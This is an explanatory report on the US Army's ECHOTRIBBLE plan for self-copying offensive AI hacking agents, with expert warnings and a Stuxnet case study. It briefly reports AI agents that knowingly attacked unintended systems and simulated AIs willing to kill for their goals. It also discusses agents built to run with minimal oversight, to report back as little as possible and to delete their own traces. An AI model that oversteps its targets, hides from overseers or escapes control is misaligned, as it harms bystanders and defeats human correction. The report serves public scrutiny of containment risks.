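# Could the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE hacking agents spread beyond their targets and harm civilian networks?

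## What ECHOTRIBBLE is and what the documents show

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army project to acquire AI agents that would move through computer networks on their own, copy themselves onto machines there, and disable the targets the Army sets. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to plan and carry out a task without a person directing each step. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and hacks those of its opponents, runs the project. It came to wide attention on 19 October 2026, when *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents that the news site The Intercept had obtained. Experts who spoke to The Intercept feared that such agents would attack the wrong systems or damage civilian networks on the way to their targets.

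Their worry is about containment, which means keeping a program, its copies and their effects within the systems the operator intended. A target is a system that the operator has authority to attack and intends to attack. Civilian spillover is damage or disruption to civilian systems that were not the target. Ordinary malicious software can also cause spillover, but its developers have at least specified in advance what it will do, whereas an agent works out how to reach the goal its operator gives it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adopted IBM's definition of agentic AI as a system that can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision.

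### The organisations involved

According to the U.S. Army (2018), Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) was founded in 2010 and has been part of US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for the armed services' cyber forces, since 2017. Its work has always included attack as well as defence. ARCYBER describes its mission as securing freedom of action for friendly forces in the cyber domain and denying it to adversaries. Until now, according to Biddle, soldiers at keyboards, such as those of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, have carried out most of the attacks.

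The Army Cyber Technology and Innovation Center, or ArCTIC, is inside ARCYBER's headquarters. ARCYBER created the center in February 2025, when it dissolved an older Technical Warfare Center. Fleischmann (2025), in *ARCYBER Data Management and Analytics Directorate*, described ArCTIC as a laboratory for innovation and future capabilities. Much of its published work concerns getting software into use faster. Wills (2026), in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, reported that one ArCTIC team had cut the average security approval time for new programs from seven months to two hours. That approval determines whether a program is secure enough to run on the Army's own systems, which is not the main concern with an offensive agent. The Army has not indicated whether ECHOTRIBBLE would go through this approval process.

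ArCTIC runs the ECHOTRIBBLE competition with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a go-between for the Army and technology companies. The Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's page *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)* lists CFIC as a hub of the defence nonprofit DEFENSEWERX. CFIC has worked with ARCYBER since December 2020 under an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a contract that lets the military buy prototypes outside most of the usual procurement rules. Its stated mission includes "delivering cyberspace effects", a military phrase that covers attacks. The Army's way of finding a vendor was not unusual, as Intelligence Community News listed an ARCYBER event on machine learning in April 2022 and a CFIC event called "AI Effects at the Edge" in April 2026.

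The project is also in line with declared policy. In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to adopt agentic AI for network defence and "disruption". In *When AI runs the operations*, Kraprayoon and Ee interpret that promise as a sign that the US government now sees autonomous agents as tools for attack as well as defence.

ECHOTRIBBLE is a competition, separate from ARCYBER's other agent programmes and with a different purpose. They are easy to confuse because ARCYBER's commander discussed the other programmes publicly in the same month. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes two of them. Task Force Lexington, which the command set up in April, trains agents to do the jobs of human network analysts, first in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and then on the Army's own network. Through Project Griffin, the Army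 is buying defensive agents. It received more than 100 submissions and narrowed the field to two companies.

### From the June event to a chosen bid

*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the fullest chronology, based on CFIC's public web pages. ArCTIC and CFIC presented the idea to outsiders on 24 June 2026 at an event in Augusta, Georgia. CFIC counted 43 attendees from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University, an Army research centre and an Air Force cyber squadron. Attending carried no obligation, so the list is weak evidence of who later bid.

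Companies then submitted 65 white papers, or short written proposals. Five companies presented to an assessment team at a virtual event from 6 to 8 October, and the team picked one on the last day. According to CFIC, all the companies knew whether they had been selected by 13 October. CFIC did not name the winner but wrote that a statement of work and a contract would follow, so in mid-October the Army had a preferred bidder but no signed contract.

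The June slides give a prototype delivery date of around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. To meet that schedule, work would have had to start in late May, a month before the Augusta event. The Army actually had 46 days between choosing a bid and the planned delivery, including the time needed to agree the contract. If the work takes six months, a prototype is more likely in April 2027 or later, though a company that already had most of the software could be quicker. No public sign of a signed contract or a delivered prototype has emerged since October, so the Army may not have met the date.

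Some coverage got the project's stage wrong. In *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, Pearl (2026) told Gizmodo readers on 19 October that the tool was "still in the whitepaper phase". By then the white papers were in, five companies had presented, and the team had made its choice on 8 October. Pearl also attributed the project to "Army Central Command" rather than ARCYBER. It would also be a mistake to treat ECHOTRIBBLE as a weapon in service. In *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов* ("The Pentagon wants to use AI agents against its enemies"), published on the Russian security site SecurityLab on 21 October, Antipov (2026) wrote that the contract was still in preparation and found no public evidence that the Army already uses such agents in real offensive operations.

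### What is public and what leaked

Much of what alarmed readers in October is on CFIC's public website. In its summary of the June event, CFIC described a tool that would move through infrastructure by itself, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". On the event page, it added that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and must work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", meaning networks where an opponent is fighting back, networks with no outside connection, and systems that run in rented data centres. Antipov also listed other CFIC requirements, including a modular design, the ability to detect changes and anomalies in the surroundings, covert operation and light use of computing resources.

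The Augusta slides are also public, and they give the most concrete description of how the software would work. In a hypothetical example meant to show vendors what the Army wants, someone loads ECHOTRIBBLE onto a laptop. The software searches the laptop's network, finds an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC, and makes a copy of itself tailored to each type of device. The evidence that the Army wants self-copying, the feature that matters most for spread, therefore does not depend on a leak.

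ARCYBER told possible contractors that ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, which leaves room for some defensive use. The statement comes from a question-and-answer document that The Intercept obtained and Biddle quoted. CFIC's pages, read alone, could give the impression that the tool is purely defensive, because they use "threats" and "anomalies", terms used by people who hunt for intruders in their own networks.

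In the same document, the Army defines neutralising, which could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". This describes the payload, the part of a program that does the intended harm, as distinct from the part that spreads it. Software that disables a machine for an hour would meet the definition, and so, it seems, would a wiper, which is malicious software that destroys data or makes a device unusable. Which of these the Army buys matters a great deal to bystanders hit by mistake, because a hospital can usually cope with a short outage, while wiped machines have to be rebuilt one at a time. The last phrase is odd because it separates the "threat" from the "target", which sounds more like removing a hostile program from a computer than attacking the computer. The drafters may have had both in mind.

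The leaked part is open to question because it rests on one news outlet, The Intercept. Stanciuc noted that The Next Web had not seen the documents. Neither had Bot Mutiny, whose *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) gives the fullest summary of The Intercept's article. ARCYBER did not answer The Intercept's questions. There is still some reason for confidence. Biddle quoted a phrase about neutralising threats and targets from an ARCYBER document for contractors, and it matches CFIC's public summary word for word. The slide that The Intercept described is also the one on CFIC's site.

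### Which requirements would limit spread

As the Army has sketched it, ECHOTRIBBLE would behave much like a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help. The Intercept made the same comparison. Some of the Army's requirements would make such a program easier to contain, while others would make it harder.

Self-replication can only widen the spread, and the tailoring in the June example makes this worse in two ways. A worm written for one operating system can't infect machines that run another, but software that can produce a version for each device it meets doesn't have that limit. And because the copies differ, a defender who has learned to recognise the Windows version may not recognise the one on the iPad. In the published example, the copying goes one step, from a laptop to three neighbouring devices. Neither CFIC nor The Intercept has reported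 a limit on how many copies the software may make, or said whether those copies may copy themselves.

The wording of that slide is also a problem. The Army wrote that the software "identifies other potential targets" on the laptop's network. Those devices seem to count as potential targets because they are within reach, not because somebody has authority to attack them and intends to do so. The slide was for vendors and is not a targeting order, and the Army may have used the word loosely. But an engineer who followed the slide would build software that copies itself first and establishes what it has reached afterwards.

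The documents require both "Self-Directed Behavior" and minimal human oversight. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's account, the agents would make many of their own decisions once inside a network. This removes the person who might notice that something has gone wrong and stop it. But self-direction could also reduce harm. A conventional worm cannot tell a military server from a clinic's appointment system unless its developers planned for the difference, while an agent might work it out from the files and names around it and leave the clinic alone. The requirement does not limit spread by itself, and whether it helps or hurts depends on how reliable the agent's judgement is and whether anyone has instructed it to treat military and civilian systems differently.

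The "predefined triggers" are the most promising safeguard for bystanders. The Army could set initial conditions that determine what the agents attack and where. A trigger could serve as a target check, with the program confirming that it has reached the intended system before it acts. A strict check would keep the payload from running on any other machine, but it would not necessarily stop the program from copying itself through a thousand computers before it reaches the one where its trigger fires. The Intercept's summary does not make clear whether "where to attack" could also confine the agent to a particular network. If it could, the triggers would limit spread as well as damage. They would still depend on the skill of the people who write them, and Antipov pointed to the obvious ways to fail: a condition drawn too broadly, a misidentified device, or a badly chosen route.

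Stealth makes spread harder to notice and does little directly to reduce it. The agents are supposed to hide from the opponent's defenders, but the same concealment would work on a civilian administrator whose network they happened to cross. Stealth does give the operator a reason to limit spread, since every extra copy is another chance of discovery. The agents' light use of memory and processing power makes them less likely to slow down or crash a machine they merely pass through, but it also makes the machine's owner less likely to find them.

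The sparse reporting is more worrying. The Intercept described agents that report back to the Army as little as possible and disguise any messages they must send. Operators normally steer an intrusion by command and control, the servers and messages they use to direct a program already inside a network. The Army wants few messages because an opponent could intercept them. But with fewer messages, the operators know less about where the copies have spread and may have no quick way of calling them back. CFIC's full name for the project, which Pearl quoted, is the "Agentic C2 Framework Tool", and C2 usually stands for command and control, so the Army may intend some means of directing the agents. It is unclear how much it could do over a channel that is silent most of the time.

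Finally, the agents would delete themselves once they had finished, ideally before the opponent noticed anything. Of all the requirements, this comes closest to a clean-up measure, because it limits how long the software stays around. But a copy that never found its target would never finish its task, so an instruction to self-delete on completion would not remove it. That would take something like an expiry date, after which the program stops spreading or acting. There is no mention of one in the CFIC records or the coverage of the leaked documents. Self-deletion also destroys evidence, so if an agent disabled the wrong system, the owner would have very little to explain the outage.

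An air-gapped system is a computer or network with no connection to outside networks. Antipov read the public requirement as an ability to work inside such a system after someone has delivered the agent there. CFIC's wording favours this reading, because it calls for a tool that works in these environments without specifying how the tool gets in. The Intercept's description of agents that hop from device to device and also hit targets on air-gapped systems could suggest that they cross the gap unaided. Antipov's narrower reading is mostly reassuring for containment, because the gap also keeps copies in, at least until somebody carries one out on a laptop or memory stick. But an operator cannot send a stop command to an agent behind the gap.

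### What the documents leave out

The largest omission from the documents is safeguards. The Intercept asked ARCYBER what it would do to prevent inadvertent damage and got no reply. The triggers and self-deletion are the only published features that would restrain the agents, and the Army appears to want them at least partly to direct the attack and to hide it. One would not expect a full safety plan in a vendor document, and the detailed requirements may come in the statement of work. But *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a research agenda by Army scholars in West Point's online repository, describes the technical robustness and governance needed to use such agents responsibly as underdeveloped.

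The underlying AI model is also unknown. Many of today's AI agents send their questions to a large model in a data centre. An agent in an air-gapped network cannot do that, and one that must keep its outside messages to a minimum can do it only rarely. It would need to bring a model along or find a machine inside the network that could run one. Yet the Army also wants the software to be light, which suggests either a small model or a design in which ordinary code handles most tasks and a model makes the difficult decisions. The choice matters for spillover because an agent needs good judgement to be trusted to spare the clinic, and smaller models generally have worse judgement.

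The vendor's name and the contract's value are also missing. Without the name, outsiders cannot look up the company's earlier products or ask whether it has built anything like this before.

The documents also don't identify who would approve a launch. The closest evidence is what Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, ARCYBER's commander, said about AI agents in general at an Army conference on 12 October, four days after the team had picked its bid. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reported him saying that all of the command's work with agents currently keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person supervises it. The agents check in with their human team every day, and a governance board inside ARCYBER decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. According to Lawrence's report, Eubank also said that none of the command's agents had "strayed"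 so far, and that the plan was to reduce the guardrails step by step as the agents learned.

Eubank does not mention ECHOTRIBBLE in either report, and the agents described there seem to work mainly on the Army's own network. A daily check-in is nearly the opposite of what is requested in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents. The Army has not explained who would decide how much freedom the new agents get. It might be the governance board, US Cyber Command or civilians in the Pentagon, presumably with a legal review at some stage. The Army has also not explained whether one approval would cover only the network where an operator releases the agent, or every network its copies reach.

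## What the experts warned in October 2026

The Intercept spoke to three outside experts about ECHOTRIBBLE: a professor of machine learning, the head of an AI security company and a researcher who studies military AI. All three had concerns, but not the same ones. There is no sign that any of them had seen a design.

### What each expert said

David Krueger is a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, an organisation that advocates a moratorium on AI development. He told Biddle that giving autonomous AI systems a mandate to "neutralize threats" was "incredibly dangerous", given the known ways current AI fails. "We've seen AI systems knowingly attack systems that were not intended targets," he said, adding that in simulations AI systems had even been willing to kill to achieve their goals.

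The word "knowingly" distinguishes this from Antipov's worry, which was about errors such as misidentifying a device. If an agent mistakes a clinic's server for a military one, a better target check could prevent the attack. If it knows the server belongs to a clinic and attacks anyway because the server is useful for reaching its goal, a check that the agent itself carries out won't help, and the safeguard has to be something the agent cannot override. Krueger was presumably thinking of incidents earlier in 2026 in which agents broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack. Those incidents are good evidence that agents cross boundaries, but only records of an agent's reasoning could show that it did so knowingly.

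Krueger's remark about simulations is weaker evidence. Researchers often design simulations so that a harmful act is the easiest way to the goal. The results show that a model can choose such an act, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Krueger also campaigns for a halt to AI development, so he is likely to take a dark view of a project like this. That is a reason to check his examples, which anyone can do, and to give less weight to his overall verdict.

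Pearl drew a milder lesson from the same incidents. In his view, rogue agents are more like complex systems that glitch unpredictably than machines with hostile intentions, and cases such as the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face have fortunately not caused major damage. He still found the prospect frightening. Whether an agent glitched or was hostile makes little difference to the owner of a disabled server, and the lack of major damage so far is only modestly reassuring, because nobody had built those agents to disable anything.

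Hyrum Anderson, co-founder and chief executive of the AI security firm Abundant, used to work in cybersecurity at Microsoft and for the US government. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked, in a line that Stanciuc also used. According to Bot Mutiny, he then asked whether an agent might go through a US water utility, because the adversary had staged its command and control there, and take the utility down too.

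This could happen because hackers often work from computers they have broken into, so that their traffic seems to come from somewhere innocent. An agent hunting for the adversary's command and control could therefore correctly identify hostile software on the utility's machine. The harm would come from disrupting the machine's other functions. If the agent removed only the intruder's program, which the Army's definition of neutralising allows, the utility would benefit, but if it disabled the whole machine, it could stop the pumps. The Army would presumably need separate authority to act inside a domestic system, but an agent following the adversary's connections might not check whose system it had entered.

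Anderson also pointed out that many organisations, including small businesses, law firms and operators of critical infrastructure, have no cybersecurity professional on staff. He worried that agents could attack them directly or harm them while attacking others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's sewer systems are surprisingly vulnerable to cyber attacks* describes, for example, thousands of separate water utilities that use computers to continuously monitor treatment plants, storage tanks and pumping stations, and that must each find and patch their own weaknesses. Anderson's company sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in people taking such risks seriously, but his point about staffing doesn't depend on his opinion of AI.

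Paul Nakasone, a former head of both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, described a similar outcome in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. In his scenario, a group with no state behind it loses control of its agents, and a sudden attack follows on something poorly protected, perhaps water or the food supply. He was not talking about the Army, which has far more money and expertise than such a group. But his scenario shows that critics of military AI are not the only people concerned about stray agents reaching utilities.

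William Marcellino is a senior behavioural scientist at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Bot Mutiny paraphrased him as saying that today's public AI technology lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a human soldier recognise when an action is a bad idea. If powerful machines have no judgement and poor scaffolding, he sees a real chance that they will pursue the goal they are given in a way their operators did not intend. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around an AI model that gives it tools and limits what it may do.

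Marcellino's warning is the most useful of the three to an engineer because it is conditional. Poor judgement might be tolerable if the scaffolding blocked every action outside a fixed list of machines. But the Army wants an agent for networks that it may not have mapped in advance, where nobody can write a complete list. A looser list would make the operation depend more on the judgement that Marcellino thinks is missing. He was speaking of public technology, so a model that the Army or its vendor had trained for this work might do better or worse.

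### What they could judge without seeing the design

The three experts can name ways in which AI agents fail and explain why the Army's requirements make some of those failures more likely. They haven't seen the winning company's design, so they can't know whether the company has dealt with those failures. None of the three put a probability on any outcome in the remarks that Biddle and Bot Mutiny reported.

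Most of what they said also rests on evidence that others can examine. Incident records can confirm or undermine Krueger's claim about past attacks. Anderson is concerned that operations damage civilian systems along the way, and the history of cyberattacks shows how often this has happened. Researchers can test whether a model recognises a bad order. Where such evidence exists, it should count for more than anyone's credentials. Testimony is most useful where it draws on practical experience that is hard to get elsewhere, such as Anderson's knowledge of how thinly staffed many organisations are.

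The three experts' agreement also shouldn't carry too much weight, because a reporter chooses whom to call and which sentences to print. An article headlined "What Could Go Wrong?" is likely to quote people who see risks. Three specialists chosen at random might have been less worried, or might have said they needed to see the software first.

### How other outlets repeated the warnings

Two technology sites covered the story on 20 October. Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* that experts warned of "disastrous consequences". The word "disastrous" seems to be the site's own. Krueger's phrase was "incredibly dangerous", while Anderson asked a question and Marcellino made a conditional statement. The writer, Etiido Uko, credited The Intercept in the opening but named no expert there. Uko described agents that work like computer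 worms and copy themselves across different operating systems.

In *ECHOTRIBBLE*, an article for eSecurity Planet, Abdullahi (2026) summarised the project as raising questions about human oversight, containment and risks to civilian networks. The summary does not attribute these concerns to anyone, and the term "containment" does not appear in the experts' reported remarks.

Pearl interviewed nobody new and took his Krueger quotation from The Intercept. Antipov gave his own account of the risks without citing an expert, and argued that the more freedom a program has, the harder it is to list the possible consequences in advance. Every expert these outlets are known to have quoted had spoken to The Intercept first. The named testimony comes from three interviews by one reporter, though a reader who saw several articles that week may have thought more experts had given warnings.

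### Four separate claims

The coverage tended to merge several fears into one, but different safeguards would address them, and some could prove true while others proved false. The table separates these fears, using the experts' remarks as Biddle and Bot Mutiny reported them.

| Claim | Krueger | Anderson | Marcellino |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacks the wrong system | Yes, citing past cases | Yes, briefly | Implied: it pursues its goal in an unintended way |
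| It damages systems on its route | No | Yes, his main point | No |
| Its copies keep spreading | No | No | No |
| No person notices in time | No | Partly: many victims have no security staff | Partly: the agent lacks a soldier's judgement |

None of the three experts warned of runaway self-replication. That fear came from press coverage, which drew it from the Army's own slide about tailored copies. Biddle compared the software to a computer worm, Tom's Hardware repeated the comparison, and Abdullahi raised the issue of containment. The fear isn't baseless, but the case for it has to rest on the Army's stated wish for self-copying software and on what earlier worms did, not on these experts' warnings.

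Copying matters for the other claims too, because each copy is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent attacks the wrong machine one time in a thousand. If a thousand copies each make one independent decision, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 63%. Real copies would not be independent, because they would share a model and its blind spots. This makes it less likely that at least one copy makes an error, but if one does, the others are likely to repeat it wherever they meet the same kind of machine.

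Even without copying itself, an agent could do serious damage, such as taking down the water utility in Anderson's example. A target check might not prevent this, because the agent in that example has found what it was looking for.

The claim that nobody would notice in time covers both the Army's operators, who might not notice because the agents seldom report back, and the owners of the affected machines, who might not because they have no one watching. Anderson spoke only about the owners. Marcellino's comparison applies to the operators, since a soldier at a keyboard can stop halfway through an attack that looks wrong, unlike one who hears from an agent only occasionally.

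### The Army's side

ARCYBER gave no answer about safeguards, and Biddle thought the risk would probably depend on whether the Army could and would impose guardrails. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Biddle also noted that AI companies have found it difficult to restrict what autonomous agents do. Officials have sent mixed signals about willingness to impose guardrails. Pearl quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promising in January to "unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers", whereas Lawrence reported that Eubank told the October conference his command had been "very deliberate" about guardrails.

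The closest thing to a reply came two months before the questions, at a conference in Augusta on 19 August. Eubank said there that his staff met every day to decide on the guardrails for their agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. They ask whether a human should answer for a given risk or an agent can. "And right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk," he said, adding that the command had not let any agents take risks on their own behalf.

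Making a commander responsible for an agent determines who answers for any damage afterwards, but it does not ensure that anyone is watching the agent. The statement that no agents are loose is a stronger assurance because it concerns control. However, it describes the situation in August 2026, and Eubank has said he means to reduce the guardrails over time.

Eubank was also talking mainly about agents that search for intruders in the Defense Department's own network. The command had 17 agent-based teams, some for general missions and some for protection, that searched the network every day. The Army owns the machines there, knows roughly what is on them, and can read the logs and disconnect an agent that misbehaves. It has few of these advantages in an adversary's network, and it may not even know that its agent has spread to a bystander's network. Eubank said that agents that make a mistake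 "get taught the way to do it" and retrain. Retraining works when somebody sees the mistake and it does little harm, which is harder to count on with agents that delete themselves.

The remark is still relevant. Some of the command's agents already act as red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. This is the closest work to ECHOTRIBBLE that the Army has described. In August, Eubank included attacking the network among the activities he was discussing. In October, according to Ceder, he spoke of using AI to attack networks as well as defend them, so his assurance about keeping a human in the loop, taken literally, covers offensive work. But the assurance can't cover a tool the Army has not yet received, so the statements, though decent evidence of how ARCYBER handles agents today, are weak evidence of how it would handle ECHOTRIBBLE's.

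The command may already be able to provide part of what Marcellino asked for. *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, published by AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, quoted Eubank saying that Task Force Lexington builds the "harnesses", or scaffolding, for its agents. However, an outside company will build ECHOTRIBBLE, and the Army has not announced who will check its work. DefenseScoop reported that ARCYBER had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable on the market, partly because of their cost. If the same policy applies to the new agents, their judgement could be worse than that of the public systems Marcellino criticised.

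The agents' speed makes them harder for humans to supervise, even on the Army's own network. Ceder reported Eubank's estimate that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent does about three months of human work between daily check-ins. Hacking may not speed up as much as analysis, but daily meetings are still too infrequent to stop a mistake that happens quickly.

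An Army speaker named Sok raised a danger that the three experts did not mention. He told an audience in August that if the Army had "a bunch of agents roaming around" with weaknesses of their own, adversaries could attack the agents and leave the Army exposed. DefenseScoop reported that the solicitation under discussion, for a defensive tool called IRON, required a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action. For ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army instead asked for few messages and for software that deletes itself.

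### The case for autonomous cyber operations

Public defences of ECHOTRIBBLE itself are hard to find, so the case for it has to come from general arguments for military AI agents. The most common is that adversaries already have them. Army officials have told Lawrence's outlet that opponents are using the technology against the United States and that it is too powerful not to use. Eubank said in August that the command needed more workers and that training agents was the quickest way to get them.

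Defenders also base their case on speed. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) described an April exercise in which executives from companies including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific to see how AI agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks. An official, apparently describing the same exercise, told AFCEA that the scenario had an adversary launching thousands of autonomous attacks at once. No human team could answer them one by one. The exercise led to several defensive projects, including Project Griffin, in which agents would respond to intruders autonomously but in conjunction with a human operator.

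This is a good argument for defence, where the attacker chooses the moment and the defender has to keep up. It is weaker for attack, because the Army decides when to begin and usually has time for someone to approve the start. An offensive agent needs speed mainly once it is inside an opponent's network that has fast AI defenders. Even then, this is a reason to let the agent react quickly within that network, but not to let it spread to others.

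Officials are considering how far to reduce human involvement in an emergency. According to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*, they described a possible "risk continuum" policy, with human oversight as the default in peacetime and a different threshold in wartime, especially during a wave of attacks. The proposal concerns defence, but if the Army applied the same thinking to ECHOTRIBBLE, it would supervise the agents least in wartime, when it would have most reason to use them.

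Some analysts go further and see agents as the basis of future military power. An essay in War on the Rocks, a site for national security commentary, sets out a theory of "agentic warfare" and what the United States should do to keep its position. Two of its writers are executives at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Defense Department, and they disclose that interest. Even if they are right that the country must adapt, it doesn't follow that the Army can contain any particular agent, and one that took down an American utility or an ally's hospital would weaken the US position.

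Another War on the Rocks essay, which comes closer to the containment problem, accepts that agents can break rules and concludes that the military should command them as it commands subordinates, who can break rules too. One precedent for trusting machines at a distance is Sea Hunter, an unmanned vessel that tracks submarines with sparse remote supervision. Eubank's command similarly treats each agent "just like a human operator".

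The comparison is only partly apt. Armies have long experience of giving people a goal and limits and then losing contact with them, but officers can rely on those subordinates because they usually recognise when an order no longer makes sense. Marcellino thinks current AI cannot do this. A commander also knows how many subordinates she has, and Sea Hunter does not copy itself, whereas an operator who released ECHOTRIBBLE might not know how many copies were running or on whose machines.

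## Stuxnet: a worm that spread widely but did little damage outside its target

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, is probably the closest public precedent for the software the Army has described. It copied itself through networks, reached an air-gapped plant and searched for particular equipment to attack. It infected about 100,000 computers, but nobody has publicly shown that it damaged machinery outside its target.

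### The attack on Natanz

Natanz is Iran's main uranium enrichment site. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed and break easily. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported that the United States and Israel set out to break more of them. The operation, code-named Olympic Games, began under President Bush and continued under President Obama. According to Sanger's sources, the US National Security Agency and an Israeli military unit wrote Stuxnet together.

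Neither government has officially confirmed this, and Sanger's sources would not let him use their names. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) pointed to a separate Washington Post article in which officials gave the same account, though the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people. *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical analysis by the security company Symantec, warned against using clues in the code to guess who wrote it, because attackers would naturally want to implicate somebody else.

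Langner (2013), a specialist in industrial control systems, distinguished two versions of Stuxnet in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. The first raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and spread only when somebody opened an infected engineering file. Somebody submitted it to an antivirus website in 2007, but nobody recognised it. The second, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors about once a month and could also copy itself across networks and onto USB sticks. Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly and leave Iran's engineers baffled. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the worm on 17 June 2010.

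The best estimate of the damage comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank that follows Iran's nuclear programme. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, they calculated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the number installed had peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, so the loss was about 12%.

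Sanger's sources gave a similar number but a later date. They told him that in the summer of 2010, after the worm became public, a new version had knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. The earlier date is more likely, because it is based on inspectors' reports. It also fits what Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2010, that a virus had reached the nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints his statement.

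Stuxnet may not have caused all the losses, since these centrifuges often broke on their own. Experts also disagree about how much it slowed Iran down. Langner and officials in the Obama administration put the delay at up to two years, but in November 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security (2010) saw no significant drop in enriched uranium output over the latest reporting period.

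### How its makers limited it

Stuxnet's most important limit was a target check. The program looked for particular Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, and altered them only if their configuration matched the one at Natanz. The payload therefore had nothing to act on in an ordinary office PC. Even after finding a match, the first version waited for a specific combination of conditions inside the plant before interfering with anything.

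This check limited the damage but did little to stop the worm from spreading, because a computer with no link to any centrifuge could still pass it on. The worm's makers seem to have wanted that. Engineers often program industrial controllers from computers that are never online, so, as Symantec explained, the worm probably had to reach those computers on a USB stick carried over from another machine.

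Two other limits did apply to copying. Once a USB stick had infected three computers, the worm deleted itself from the stick. The worm could still spread quickly under this limit. If each of the three computers passes the worm to a new stick, which infects three more, new infections triple every round, and the tenth round alone adds 59,049. The limit also applied only to USB sticks, and the worm had several ways to spread across a local network.

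The makers also gave the worm an expiry date of 24 June 2012. The worm checked the date when it arrived on a computer and again before it copied itself to a USB stick, and it stopped if the date had passed. The expiry date fell three years after the self-copying version first appeared and two years after its discovery, so it did nothing to limit the outbreak of 2010. Symantec noted that worms of this kind usually keep spreading among unpatched computers, and the expiry should have stopped this after that date. It probably did not disable the malicious code on controllers that were already sabotaged, because Langner found nothing in the software that could do so.

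Stuxnet also ran only on certain versions of Windows and quit on 64-bit machines, though this restriction may have been a by-product of its design. In the Army's published example, ECHOTRIBBLE would instead produce a version of itself for each type of device it found.

### How far it spread

Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's command-and-control servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September its researchers had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, followed by Indonesia and India. Nearly all of the roughly 40,000 machines outside Iran presumably belonged to bystanders.

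The real total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only machines that contacted those servers, which air-gapped computers could not do. Iran also blocked the connections in August, so new Iranian infections stopped appearing in the figures.

Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, which let Symantec trace about 12,000 infections back to their origin. The attackers started with ten infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. One of these infections, in March 2010, led to 69% of the traced cases. The attackers released an almost identical version in April, partly at the same organisation, and it spread much less.

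Symantec suggested that the March copy might have reached a department with weaker security, but cautioned that the recovered samples were a small share of the total and could be misleading. If the difference is real, a worm's spread is hard to predict in a laboratory, because two nearly identical programs can travel very different distances depending on whose computer they reach first.

### Why it got out

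According to Sanger, Obama's advisers told him that the worm had escaped by accident. They blamed a coding error that had let it spread from the centrifuge equipment to a computer that an engineer had plugged into it. When the engineer later took the computer out of the plant and connected it to the internet, the worm did not detect that it had left Natanz and began copying itself around the world. One briefer suspected that the Israelis had introduced the error when they modified the code, and Vice President Biden was sure they had, but Sanger could not establish who was responsible.

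Langner argues that this story "cannot be true". An infected controller held only the payload, not the code that spreads the worm, so a laptop could not have caught the worm from it. The worm moved between computers that shared a network or exchanged files on USB sticks, rather than picking random victims on the internet. It could still travel between continents, because contractors at Natanz took their laptops to other clients and some companies connect distant sites through private links over the internet. Each copy that could get online also sent its operators the name and address of the computer it had reached, which suggests to Langner that the operators expected the worm to reach outsiders and wanted to know where it went.

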